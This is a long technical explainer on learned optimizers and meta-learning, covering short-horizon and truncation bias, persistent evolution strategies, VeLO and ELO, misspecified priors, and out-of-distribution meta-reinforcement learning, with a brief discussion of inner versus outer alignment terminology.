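A learned optimizer is a set of weights and, unlike Adam, doesn't come with an explanation of why it works. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent optimizers that received only the gradient as input, then analyzed how they worked. They used four small problems: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, and two small classification tasks. On each problem, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp (an optimizer similar to Adam) and Adam, even though the researchers had tried 2,500 settings per problem to tune these standard optimizers.

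The researchers froze a learned optimizer's memory at one moment, fed in gradients of different sizes and plotted the resulting updates. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the step size. The learned optimizers' curves flattened for large gradients, which is *gradient clipping*, a common technique that keeps a single extreme gradient from changing the weights too much. The flattening was strong on the curved valley, where extreme gradients occur, and nearly absent on linear regression. On handwritten digit recognition, one of the classification tasks, the curve turned back towards zero for very large gradients. The researchers don't know what use this has, if any.

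To find momentum, they studied how the memory changes from step to step. With the gradient held at zero, the memory settles at a resting point. Close to that point the network's equations are nearly linear, and they separate into independent directions that each follow

$$v_j^{k+1}=\beta_j v_j^k+\alpha_j g^k+\text{const.}$$

Here $v_j^k$ is the position of the memory along direction $j$ at step $k$, $g^k$ is the gradient, and $\beta_j$ sets how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. On linear regression, one partly trained optimizer used a single direction, and its $\beta$ and $\alpha$ matched the best settings for hand-tuned momentum. That direction alone behaved almost exactly like the whole network. With more training, the optimizer beat momentum.

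The learned optimizers also developed step-size schedules. On linear regression and digit recognition, the memory kept moving even when the gradient was zero, along directions that don't change the optimizee's weights but do change the slope of the plot of update against gradient, which is the step size. The step size therefore rose and then fell on its own, much like the warm-up and decay that engineers program by hand. A series of large gradients also moved the memory to a region with a smaller step size. RMSProp has a similar effect, but the learned optimizers used a new mechanism.

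Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that they identified the parts but not how they work together. Their optimizers were also far simpler than VeLO, which Metz and colleagues studied only through its behavior. VeLO's step sizes, too, rose early in a run and fell later, although nobody had programmed a schedule. They also differed by up to a factor of a million between parts of the same network.

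## Why do optimizers trained on short runs fail on long ones?

Learned optimizers develop step-size schedules that suit the length of the runs they trained on. Those runs are mostly short because the outer loop needs many thousands of updates, and computing each one requires training other networks. Designers hope the learned rule will work on runs ten or a hundred times longer, but often it doesn't.

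One cause is *short-horizon bias*, which arises when the outer objective scores the learner too early. An optimizer scored on the loss after 100 steps learns whatever lowers the loss within 100 steps, even if this slows progress later. Another cause is *truncation bias*, which arises when the outer loop estimates the gradient from short segments of the run and misses each segment's effects on later ones. This can happen even when the outer objective covers the whole run. A perfect gradient estimate would remove truncation bias but not short-horizon bias.

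### Looking one step ahead

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explained short-horizon bias with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a bowl with its lowest point at 0 and a different curvature $h_i$ along each direction $i$. At every step, the optimizer sees a bowl of the right shape in the wrong place, with its lowest point at a random position $c_i$ that has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_i^2$. This imitates ordinary training, where each small batch of data gives a slightly different gradient. Here the gradient is $h_i(\theta_i-c_i)$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ leads to

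$$\theta_i'=(1-\alpha h_i)\,\theta_i+\alpha h_i c_i.$$

Let $A_i$ be the expected squared distance from the optimum along direction $i$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$A_i'=(1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2.$$

The first term is the old error, which the step shrinks, and the second is the error that the noise adds. The part of the loss that training can reduce is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_iA_i$. A *greedy* optimizer picks the step size that makes this sum as small as possible after one step. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero yields

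$$\alpha_{\text{greedy}}=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Because of the powers of $h$, the steep directions dominate both sums, and the greedy step size mostly ignores the flat ones.

### Two directions, 250 steps

Suppose there are two directions. The steep one has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting squared distance of 1. The flat one has curvature 0.01, noise variance 100 and a starting squared distance of 100. At the start, each contributes 0.5 to the reducible loss.

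The first greedy step size is $1.01/2.0002\approx0.505$. That step halves the squared error in the steep direction but lowers the squared error in the flat direction only from 100 to 99. Most of the remaining error in the steep direction is now noise, which smaller steps average out, so the next greedy step size is 0.34. By step 250 the greedy step size has fallen to about 0.017, which reduces the squared error in the flat direction by only about 0.03% per step.

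The table compares the greedy schedule to two others, one with a fixed step size and one that keeps the step size large for most of the run and then turns greedy.

| Schedule | Squared error left, steep (from 1) | Squared error left, flat (from 100) | Reducible loss left (from 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy for 250 steps | 0.009 | 85 | 0.43 |
| Fixed at 0.5 for 250 steps | 0.33 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for 200 steps, then greedy for 50 | 0.02 | 13 | 0.07 |

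The fixed step size makes steady progress in the flat direction, but noise keeps the squared error in the steep direction at a third. Dropping the step size late removes most of that error within 50 steps, but nothing can make up for lost progress in the flat direction that quickly.

The greedy schedule is still ahead early on, with a reducible loss of 0.48 after 30 steps against 0.54 for the fixed step size, and it stays ahead until about step 50. An outer loop that compared the two at step 30 would choose the greedy schedule, which ends up with twice the loss.

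### When greed does no harm

Wu and colleagues prove that with only one direction, the greedy schedule is the best possible for every horizon. The state of the run is then a single number, $A$, and a smaller $A$ now leads to a smaller $A$ at the end, whatever step sizes come later. The same reasoning works for many directions with equal curvature, because their recursions add up to one recursion for the total squared error. The greedy schedule does harm when directions that need different step sizes have to share one.

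Without noise, whether greedy choices hurt in the long run depends on momentum. An optimizer that greedily chooses both its step size and its momentum reproduces *conjugate gradient*, a classical method. On a noise-free quadratic, no other gradient-based method reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps. Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee. In the two-direction example without noise, a step of size 1 would remove all the error in the steep direction, and a second step of size 100 would remove the rest. Greedy gradient descent instead takes steps of about 1.01 and then 50.5, which leaves 24% of the loss.

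*Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) traces the general result to a 1953 paper by Young, which showed that if the curvatures of a quadratic lie in a known range, the best step sizes planned in advance vary from step to step. Altschuler showed in 2018 that varying them also helps on convex functions that aren't quadratic. For curvatures between 1 and 4, the best constant step size, 2/5, leaves at most 60% of the distance to the optimum at each step. Alternating between 1/3 and 1/2 leaves at most about 58% per step on average. One-step reasoning can therefore be suboptimal even without noise, but in the worked example, noise causes the step size to collapse.

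### Tests on larger problems

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 directions and with momentum. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 for the greedy schedule, 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule they optimized for the loss at step 250. The optimized schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps before lowering it. When they removed the noise, the optimized and greedy schedules matched.

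They then trained a small network on handwritten digits with the schedule

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

and let an outer loop tune the initial step size $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$. They used exact outer gradients and thousands of outer steps, so that any failure would come from the objective and not from poor optimization of it. The horizons were 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The 100-step horizon produced a value of $\beta$ more than 100 times larger than the 20,000-step horizon did. An exponent that suits 100 steps can be disastrous later. To cut the step size to a tenth within 100 steps, for instance, $\beta$ has to be about 116, and by step 20,000 the same formula would have divided the step size by about $10^{81}$.

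After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the schedule tuned for all 20,000. The difference in test error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had the outer loop adjust the step size and momentum during training by looking five steps ahead. On both handwritten digits and small photographs, it soon cut the step size to very small values, whatever its starting value. When they used the same batch of data for all five steps, which removes the noise from the lookahead, the outer loop set step sizes so large that training became unstable. They conclude that a horizon of 100 steps, typical of work at the time, leads to step sizes that are too small by several orders of magnitude.

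They suggest that larger batches, which reduce noise, or methods that even out the curvature might make short horizons safe. *Celo2*'s fixed orthonormalizing step equalizes an update's strength across directions, so it may help for this reason, although the comparisons with Adam and Muon don't test that explanation. The bias is also harmless if the real runs are as short as the training runs, as when a network has to learn from a handful of examples.

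### What truncation leaves out

An outer loop that scores the whole run can still go wrong if it truncates gradients at segment boundaries. Suppose a run has three segments. The optimizer's weights $\phi$ determine the updates in each segment, and those updates affect the loss in that segment and every later one, which makes six effects. A truncated gradient counts only the three effects within a segment. The three it omits are often the benefits of large steps, because the noise from a large step raises the loss immediately, while its progress in flat directions lowers the loss later.

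*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* isolates this effect by keeping the run at 10,000 steps and changing only the length of the segments. The outer loop tuned only Adam's step size, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The starting value, 0.001, was close to the best one. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the step size and the outer loss got worse. With segments of 1,000 steps or more, it raised the step size and the outer loss improved. Early segments pushed the step size strongly up and later ones pushed it slightly down, and for short segments the sum of these pushes tended to have the wrong sign.

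Longer segments reduce the bias but bring back exploding gradients. The researchers therefore smoothed the outer loss and combined two unbiased gradient estimates, giving more weight to whichever varied less. This let them train an optimizer on runs of 10,000 steps, and the optimizer beat tuned hand-designed methods in wall-clock time on the kind of image classifier it had trained on. But the approach still needed long segments, which took a lot of compute.

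### Persistent evolution strategies

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) shows how to use short segments without the bias. With ordinary evolution strategies, the outer loop starts all the noisy copies of the optimizer from the same inner state, compares their losses after $K$ steps and discards the copies. The next segment starts from a run without noise, so the estimate omits any effect of one segment on the next.

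In persistent evolution strategies, or PES, each copy keeps its own inner network from one segment to the next, so the effects of old noise remain in that network's weights. Each copy also gets fresh noise $\varepsilon_k$ in segment $k$ and keeps a running total, $\xi_k=\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k$. The outer loop multiplies the segment's loss $L_k$ by this total instead of by the latest noise alone:

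$$\hat g_k=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_k^{(i)}L_k^{(i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the noise added to the optimizer's weights.

A small example shows why the total is needed. Suppose the optimizer has one weight and a run has two segments. Apart from constants, let the losses be

$$L_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad L_2=\varepsilon_2-5\varepsilon_1.$$

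Each unit increase in the weight adds 1 to the loss in the segment where it acts, but an increase in the first segment also lowers the second segment's loss by 5. The real optimizer uses the same weight in both segments, so the true derivative of the total loss is $1+1-5=-3$, and the outer loop should raise the weight.

The noise in different segments is independent, so the average of $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ is 0, while the averages of $\varepsilon_1^2$ and $\varepsilon_2^2$ are $\sigma^2$. Ordinary evolution strategies on segments multiply $L_1$ by $\varepsilon_1$ and $L_2$ by $\varepsilon_2$. After division by $\sigma^2$, each product averages 1, so the estimate is $+2$ and the outer loop lowers the weight. PES multiplies $L_2$ by $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ instead, and after the same division that product averages $1-5=-4$. Adding the 1 from the first segment gives $-3$, the correct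 answer.

The example is linear, and Vicol and colleagues prove that PES has no bias when the outer loss is quadratic. For other losses, it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. Its main drawback is variance. In a test on a text of 10,000 characters, the variance of the estimate fell at first as the researchers cut the text into more segments, then grew in proportion to the number of segments. Another problem is that the outer loop changes the optimizer partway through a run, so the inner network's state comes partly from older versions of the optimizer. Smaller outer steps reduce this effect but slow down outer training.

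Vicol and colleagues also tuned the schedule that Wu and colleagues had used for handwritten digits, on runs of 5,000 steps with segments of 10 or 100 steps. Ordinary evolution strategies settled on poor values, while PES found good ones. They then trained a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps, cut into segments of four. PES reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies, and its results varied less between random starting points. Li, Harrison and colleagues later studied a class of such unbiased methods in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023). They found that the one with the least variance reuses noise, and it converged faster in their experiments.

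PES estimates the gradient of whatever objective the designers choose. If they end every training run at 2,000 steps, they get a good estimate of the gradient for 2,000-step runs.

### VeLO on long runs

VeLO, Google's large general-purpose optimizer, shows that a learned optimizer can fail on long runs even when it was trained without truncation. Metz and colleagues trained every inner network to the end of its run and scored the final loss. Most of the outer training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, and a later stage went up to 200,000. VeLO's performance relative to hand-designed optimizers declined as runs approached 200,000 steps and declined further beyond that. On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, it was far better than the tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 or more, it did worse than the baseline and worse than it had on shorter runs.

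VeLO adjusts its updates to the run length that the user enters, so the loss typically drops sharply just before the planned end, much as it does in the worked example when the step size falls late. Entering the wrong length can therefore bring back the short-horizon problem. Rezk and colleagues noted that when VeLO was given too short a length and missed the molecule target, it had behaved "too greedily" and settled on a poor solution.

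The dependence on run length also makes it hard to extend a run. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing training on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 steps in total. Carrying on past the planned end was the worst method in 52% of cases. Keeping VeLO's memory and raising the planned length to the new total was the best in 49%, but a single uninterrupted run beat this method slightly more than half the time. Starting VeLO on a network that another optimizer had partly trained made the loss jump, because every network in VeLO's outer training had begun with random weights.

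### ELO

By 2026, the standard practice was to combine PES with fairly short inner runs. The usual recipe for Celo2 samples the length of each run log-uniformly between 100 and 2,000 steps, so half of the runs last less than about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues wanted to train language models that needed more than 18,000 steps and image classifiers that needed 50,000.

The obvious remedy, training on longer runs, is difficult because a half-trained optimizer makes errors that build up over a run. Late in the run the loss may diverge, producing gradients so large and noisy that they disrupt outer training. Huang and colleagues also point out that every new run begins with a randomly initialized network, so the outer loop keeps spending compute on early steps that the optimizer has already learned to handle. In July 2026 they proposed *Efficient Long-hOrizon learning* (ELO), which deals with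 both problems.

ELO's *resume buffer* stores the state of an inner run at the step where its loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the loss diverged. The next run starts from the stored state 80% of the time and from a fresh network otherwise. Each stretch lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a run can resume repeatedly. In one test, the furthest run reached step 91,221 with a resume probability of 90%, compared with step 5,153 at 10%. The buffer also stores the running totals that PES needs, so resuming adds no truncation bias.

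With *expert supervision*, the learned optimizer starts out by imitating a hand-designed one. At outer step $t$, the inner network moves by a mixture of the two optimizers' updates, with weight $1-\alpha_t$ on the expert and $\alpha_t$ on the learner. Here $\alpha_t$ is a mixing weight that rises from 0 to 1 over outer training. The outer loss changes in the same way:

$$L^{\text{outer}}=(1-\alpha_t)\bigl[0.7\,L^{\text{direction}}+0.3\,L^{\text{size}}\bigr]+\alpha_t L^{\text{task}}.$$

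The terms in brackets penalize updates that differ from the expert's in direction or size. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learner can improve on its expert. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, and Adam was best for a simpler learned optimizer that treats each weight separately.

The researchers tested the parts separately and together on the simpler optimizer. The buffer alone made outer training unstable and gave poor results. Expert supervision alone helped a lot, and adding the buffer helped further, especially late in long runs. Much of the gain therefore came from copying an optimizer that people had designed for long runs. Copying also avoids the horizon problem, because the imitation terms don't depend on how soon an update lowers the loss.

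Outer training with ELO took 4 hours 23 minutes for the simpler optimizer and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2, each on a single H100 GPU. On ImageNet, ELO raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 32.1% to 75.2% with the simpler optimizer, but only from 75.9% to 76.4% with Celo2. The ELO-trained version of Celo2 also beat Muon on the GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. The larger of these wins is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same model and data to choose the 80% resume probability.

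On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, ELO improved on the original Celo2 but still lost to Muon. Run length doesn't explain why it lost, since the run took 19,274 steps, compared with 19,074 for the 124-million-parameter model. But the larger model had about ten times as many parameters, and Huang and colleagues had trained their optimizers only on networks with a single layer of 32 units.

### Inner misalignment or a badly chosen objective?

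Short-horizon bias looks like a case of what Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. Wu and colleagues wanted a low loss after 20,000 steps, but their 100-step objective rewarded something else. Better outer optimization wouldn't have helped, and they warn that it can make the results worse, because a poorly optimized outer loop sometimes gets stuck at step sizes that happen to work. Their outer loop also learned only two numbers, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$, which are too few to encode an inner objective. The bias can therefore occur without inner misalignment.

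The argument for calling this failure inner misalignment is its similarity to that of the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. Lowering the loss soon and lowering it eventually require similar updates on short runs but different ones on long runs. One could say that the designers meant the outer loop to teach the second goal, but the optimizer learned the first. VeLO fits this reading better than the step-size schedules do, because its outer objective was the final loss, which is what its designers wanted, and it did well on that objective until the runs became too long.

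However, "lower the loss soon" describes the optimizer's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish such a *behavioral objective* from a mesa-objective, which the system must use in a search. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective. VeLO could fail on long runs because its network receives inputs unlike any in its training, even if it is not pursuing a different goal.

Researchers also disagree about what to call a failure to generalize. The essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if the outer loop fully optimizes its objective, any failure in deployment is an outer one, because the training environment did not represent the real one well enough. On this view, VeLO's trouble past 200,000 steps is an outer failure. One critic replied that almost every problem would then count as outer, since no training environment matches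 the real world exactly. The critic would reserve "inner" for cases where a mesa-optimizer deliberately chooses the bad behaviour to further its goals, and would call other generalization failures robustness problems. "Robustness problem" seems the best description of VeLO's failure, since nobody has shown that VeLO has goals of its own.

Truncation bias doesn't fit either label well. The objective can be exactly right, but the outer loop still fails to optimize it because its gradient is wrong. The essay attributes all inner failures to imperfect outer optimization, but its author worries about the ones where an inner optimizer exploits the imperfection. A truncated gradient pushes the outer loop in the wrong direction even when the inner optimizer exploits nothing.

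*Pop quiz*, an essay on how alignment researchers use these terms, recommends asking about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data instead of sorting every failure into "inner" or "outer". For learned optimizers, those questions lead more directly to a remedy. A 100-step score is poor feedback about a 20,000-step run, so the designers need a longer horizon. VeLO's feedback was sound, so its designers need longer runs in the training data.

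## What happens when a task lies outside the training distribution?

Suppose a learner trains only on coins that land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, in equal numbers, and then has to predict the tosses of a fair coin. The ideal predictor for this training distribution multiplies the odds that it has a 90% coin by 9 after each head and divides them by 9 after each tail, because a head is nine times as likely from a 90% coin as from a 10% coin, and the reverse holds for tails. If heads lead tails by $d$, the odds are $9^d$ to one, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $0.1+0.8\cdot 9^d/(1+9^d)$.

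| Heads minus tails | Probability of a 0.9 coin | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails drifts at random. After 100 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 8, and the predictor's odds are then about 43 million to one in favor of one kind of coin, although the fair coin is neither kind. Later tosses reverse the lead, and the odds come to favor the other kind just as strongly. The predictor gives 0.5 only when heads and tails are exactly level, which happens at toss 100 with a probability of about 8%.

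When the true coin was in the training collection, the learner's total extra loss stayed below a fixed limit, however long the lifetime. Here the extra loss grows by roughly 0.74 bits per toss and comes to about 62 bits after 100 tosses. A predictor that ignored the tosses and always gave 0.5 would have no extra loss.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) discusses a Bayesian agent in this position. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the probabilities may never converge when none of the options is true. The fair coin is a special case because it is equally far from both options. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the lead of heads over tails grows by 0.2 per toss on average, so the predictor settles on the 0.9 coin.

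In both cases the predictor updates correctly on every toss, and only its assumption about the possible coins is wrong. A trained network can also fail because its adaptation breaks down. A training lifetime of 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads has a probability of about $5\times10^{-24}$, so the network never encounters such a history in training. Given one, its memory might end up in a state where the output stays at 0.9 regardless of later tosses. Comparing the network with the ideal learner for its training distribution on the same history distinguishes the two failures. If they agree, the failure comes from the assumption, and if the network ignores evidence that the ideal learner would use, its adaptation has broken down. Learned optimizers that diverge on unfamiliar kinds of network seem to fail in this second way.

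### How much does a slightly wrong prior cost?

The fair coin is an extreme case, because training never included one. Often a task does appear in training, but less frequently than in use. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much reward a learner can lose from such a mismatch. Their learner uses Thompson sampling on a bandit for $H$ pulls, with a prior whose total variation distance from the true one is $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of tasks. If fair coins make up 1% of lifetimes in use and none in training, and the other tasks keep the same relative proportions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

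If the average payouts of any two arms differ by at most $B$, the learner loses at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

in expected reward, compared with the same algorithm using the right prior. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to choose differently. At each pull, the probability that the two versions choose different arms is at most the distance between their current probabilities over tasks. On some histories the evidence drives these further apart than the priors were, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the average distance is at most $2\varepsilon$. Over $H$ pulls, the probability of any difference is therefore at most $2H\varepsilon$. The other factor of $H$ comes from the damage, since one different choice can lead to a different history and cost up to $B$ on every pull.

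With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and payouts between 0 and 1, the bound is half a coin for a lifetime of 5 pulls and 2 coins for 10 pulls. At 50 pulls it is 50 coins, which is the most the learner could have earned, so the bound is uninformative. For bandits with many more arms than pulls, and $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/H$, Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, so a better proof could not remove the square of $H$ in general.

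The bound extends to other algorithms whose choices change gradually with the task probabilities, but not to all Bayesian learners. For example, an algorithm that pulls a certain arm whenever there is any chance that it is best could change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it allows a large loss on the 1% of lifetimes with fair coins.

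### How much does an imperfect learner lose on rare tasks?

Simchowitz and colleagues assume a learner that reasons perfectly from a wrong prior. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study the opposite case, a network whose training distribution includes the task but which only approximates the ideal predictor. Suppose its average log-loss over a whole lifetime is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal. For a task that makes up a fraction $w$ of training, they prove that the squared prediction error, summed over the lifetime, is at most about

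$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term applies even to the ideal predictor, and the second comes from approximating it. An error on a task that appears in one lifetime in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its size to the training loss, so the average gap can be small even when that error is large. With $\eta=0.1$, the two terms are 3 and 0.8 when $w=1/8$, and about 10 and 100 when $w=1/1000$.

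Li and Teng prove that the second term can be this large with a *rare-prefix construction*. Suppose one training lifetime in 1,000 comes from a source that repeats a fixed pattern of zeros and ones, and that no other training task could produce its first 20 symbols. Take the ideal predictor and, after these 20 symbols, replace its next 100 predictions with a probability of 1/2 for each symbol. Each replacement adds at most 1 bit to the training loss, and only in one lifetime in 1,000, so the average loss rises by at most 0.1 bits per lifetime. On the pattern itself, however, each replacement adds $(1-\tfrac12)^2+(0-\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac12$ to the squared error, for a total of 50.

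In general, if the beginning has probability $q$ in training, the loss allows about $\eta/q$ such guesses. For infinitely many tasks under a universal prior, $q$ is not much larger than $w$, so the $\eta/w$ term is optimal up to a constant factor. The altered predictor clearly fails to adapt. The history contains all the evidence it needs, but it stops using that evidence, and this would barely increase the outer loop's loss.

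When tasks are weighted by how often they occur in training, the average extra squared error is at most about $0.7\eta$, or 0.07 in this example, because weighting each task's error by $w$ cancels the $1/w$. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark that averages over tasks this way and still fail badly on a few rare ones, though the theorem doesn't establish how often real training produces such a network.

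Li and Teng also cover moderate shifts, where no task becomes more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training. The average extra error, compared with the ideal predictor for the new mix of tasks, is then at most

$$0.7\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a family of tasks makes up 1% of training and 100% of use, so that $C=100$. With $\eta=0.1$, the bound is about 23. If the designers raise the family's share of training to 10% and get equally close to the ideal, the bound falls to about 5.5. Li and Teng therefore recommend training more often on important but rare tasks. But if a task never appears in training, no finite $C$ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee, so only experiments can show what a network does there.

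### Predictors on new tasks

Cagnetta and Christensen found a result similar to the two-coin example. They trained a one-layer transformer on documents from 32 topics, with 64 possible symbols, and tested it on a new topic. Its loss stayed higher than if it had given all 64 symbols equal probability. On familiar topics it matched the ideal predictor for 32 topics, so it probably failed on the new one because it treated the document as if it came from one of the 32. A transformer trained on 8,192 topics learned the new topic from context about as well as the general add-one rule does.

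An imperfect network can also do better than the ideal predictor on tasks excluded from training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, a task is a hidden vector, and training used only vectors within a certain angle of one direction. The ideal predictor for that distribution can only choose vectors in that region, so on an excluded task it can at best choose the nearest allowed one. The trained transformers had a lower error than this on excluded tasks because they had not fitted the ideal predictor exactly. In the coin example, a network that had learned something closer to counting heads would likewise beat the ideal predictor on the fair coin. Departing from the ideal predictor can therefore reduce error on excluded tasks, even though it increases error on rare tasks in Li and Teng's worst case.

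### Agents that keep updating their weights

In reinforcement learning, a wrong assumption about the task also affects what the agent explores. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested three algorithms, RL², VariBAD and MAML, on tasks excluded from training. RL² and VariBAD are both memory-based learners, but VariBAD trains a separate module to predict the environment and passes that module's estimate of the task to the policy. MAML learns starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can adapt quickly, so its weights keep changing on the new task.

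Researchers call a learning algorithm *consistent* if, with unlimited data, it finds the best solution to any task. They conventionally count MAML as consistent because it uses gradient descent, although Xiong and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning has no such guarantee in theory. Frozen learners don't count as consistent, because their learning procedure comes from training and might not work on other tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) made the same point earlier about learned adaptation.

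In the simplest test, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. Training puts the goals in one quarter of the edge and testing puts them in another. In other tests, a simulated two-legged runner has to reach speeds outside its training range, or switch from running at a set speed to running as far as possible in one direction. The hardest transfer is between this runner and a four-legged body. The score is

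$$\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R$ is the reward on the new task. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch on that task, and a negative score means it did worse than a network with random weights. The table gives averages over all the combinations of training and test tasks.

| Method | Circle | Circle, reward only near goal | Running speed | Speed to direction | Between bodies |
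|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The frozen learners mostly failed to adapt to the new task, but training all their weights further on it recovered much of the lost performance. The comparison is uneven, since the frozen learners had a few episodes and the others had between 2 and 10 million steps. On the circle, further training of RL² or VariBAD usually took longer than training a new agent from scratch.

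The negative scores on the circle suggest that the agents did something purposeful but wrong. The reward there is minus the distance to the goal, so an agent that walks to the wrong side can do worse than one that hardly moves. The scores can't show whether such an agent still responded to the reward, but recorded paths are more informative. Xiong and colleagues trained VariBAD on goals to the left, then put the goal on the right and gave a reward only close to it. The frozen agent followed the same path to the left each time. Its training distribution explains the direction, but a learner whose only mistake was to assume a goal on the left should have searched other parts of the left side after finding nothing. The agent therefore seems both to have assumed the wrong side and to have failed to adapt when it found no reward there.

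MAML's failure on the same task shows that being able to update the weights isn't always enough. The agent explored only in the trained direction and never received a reward, so every gradient was zero and its weights never changed. VariBAD and RL² did somewhat better when updated, because parts of their training don't depend on finding a reward. In VariBAD, for instance, updating the module that predicts the environment changed the policy's inputs, so the agent began to wander and sometimes found the goal.

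This repair replaces the learned procedure with a hand-designed one. Someone has to decide when to start it, because Xiong and colleagues found that updating on familiar tasks could temporarily lower performance. Mendonca and colleagues had already proposed a variant that uses gradient descent to adapt a model of the environment, which needs less data than adapting a policy. Their method then uses the model to rewrite stored experience from the training tasks as if it had come from the new task, and trains the policy on the result.

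### Gradient steps inside the memory

*METTA* builds the updates into the learner's memory. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, replaced the usual hidden state with a small model $f$ whose parameters $\mathcal M$ change at every step, including during testing:

$$\mathcal M_t=\mathcal M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_{\mathcal M}\,\tfrac12\bigl\|f_{\mathcal M_{t-1}}(k_t)-v_t\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a learned step size, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are learned summaries of the current observation, action and reward. The memory learns to predict $v_t$ from $k_t$. The outer loop trains everything else, including how the summaries are computed and the memory's starting parameters, and all of this stays frozen on a new task. The memory resets to its starting parameters in each episode, and a separate component reads a summary of every earlier episode.

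On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, METTA succeeded in more than 50% of attempts at families of tasks it had not trained on, up to about 40 percentage points more than other methods, and did much better than RL².

The gradient steps don't seem to explain this transfer. When Najar and colleagues switched them off, success on one of the two held-out benchmarks barely changed. The agent can see the goal's position in that benchmark, so it mainly has to identify the family of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, however, the version without the steps started far behind and had not caught up after 25 episodes, and its performance also dropped sharply in a maze with rare rewards. The memory's internal states for held-out tasks were close to those for related training tasks, which suggests that the agent treats an unfamiliar family as a familiar one. This is also an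 assumption error, but a useful one when the tasks require similar movements. Something similar may explain why ORBIT's language model, which trained on five games, also improved at two others.

### Inferring unfamiliar rewards

A learner may also do better if designers take the inference of rewards out of its weights. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system, MetaBFM, that learns a list of features $\phi(s)$ for each state $s$. It trains a policy to pursue many different objectives of the form $\phi(s)\cdot z$, where the vector $z$ sets how much each feature counts. On a new task, the agent estimates $z$ from the rewards $r_i$ it has received so far:

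$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\bigl(r_i-\phi(s_i)\cdot z\bigr)^2.$$

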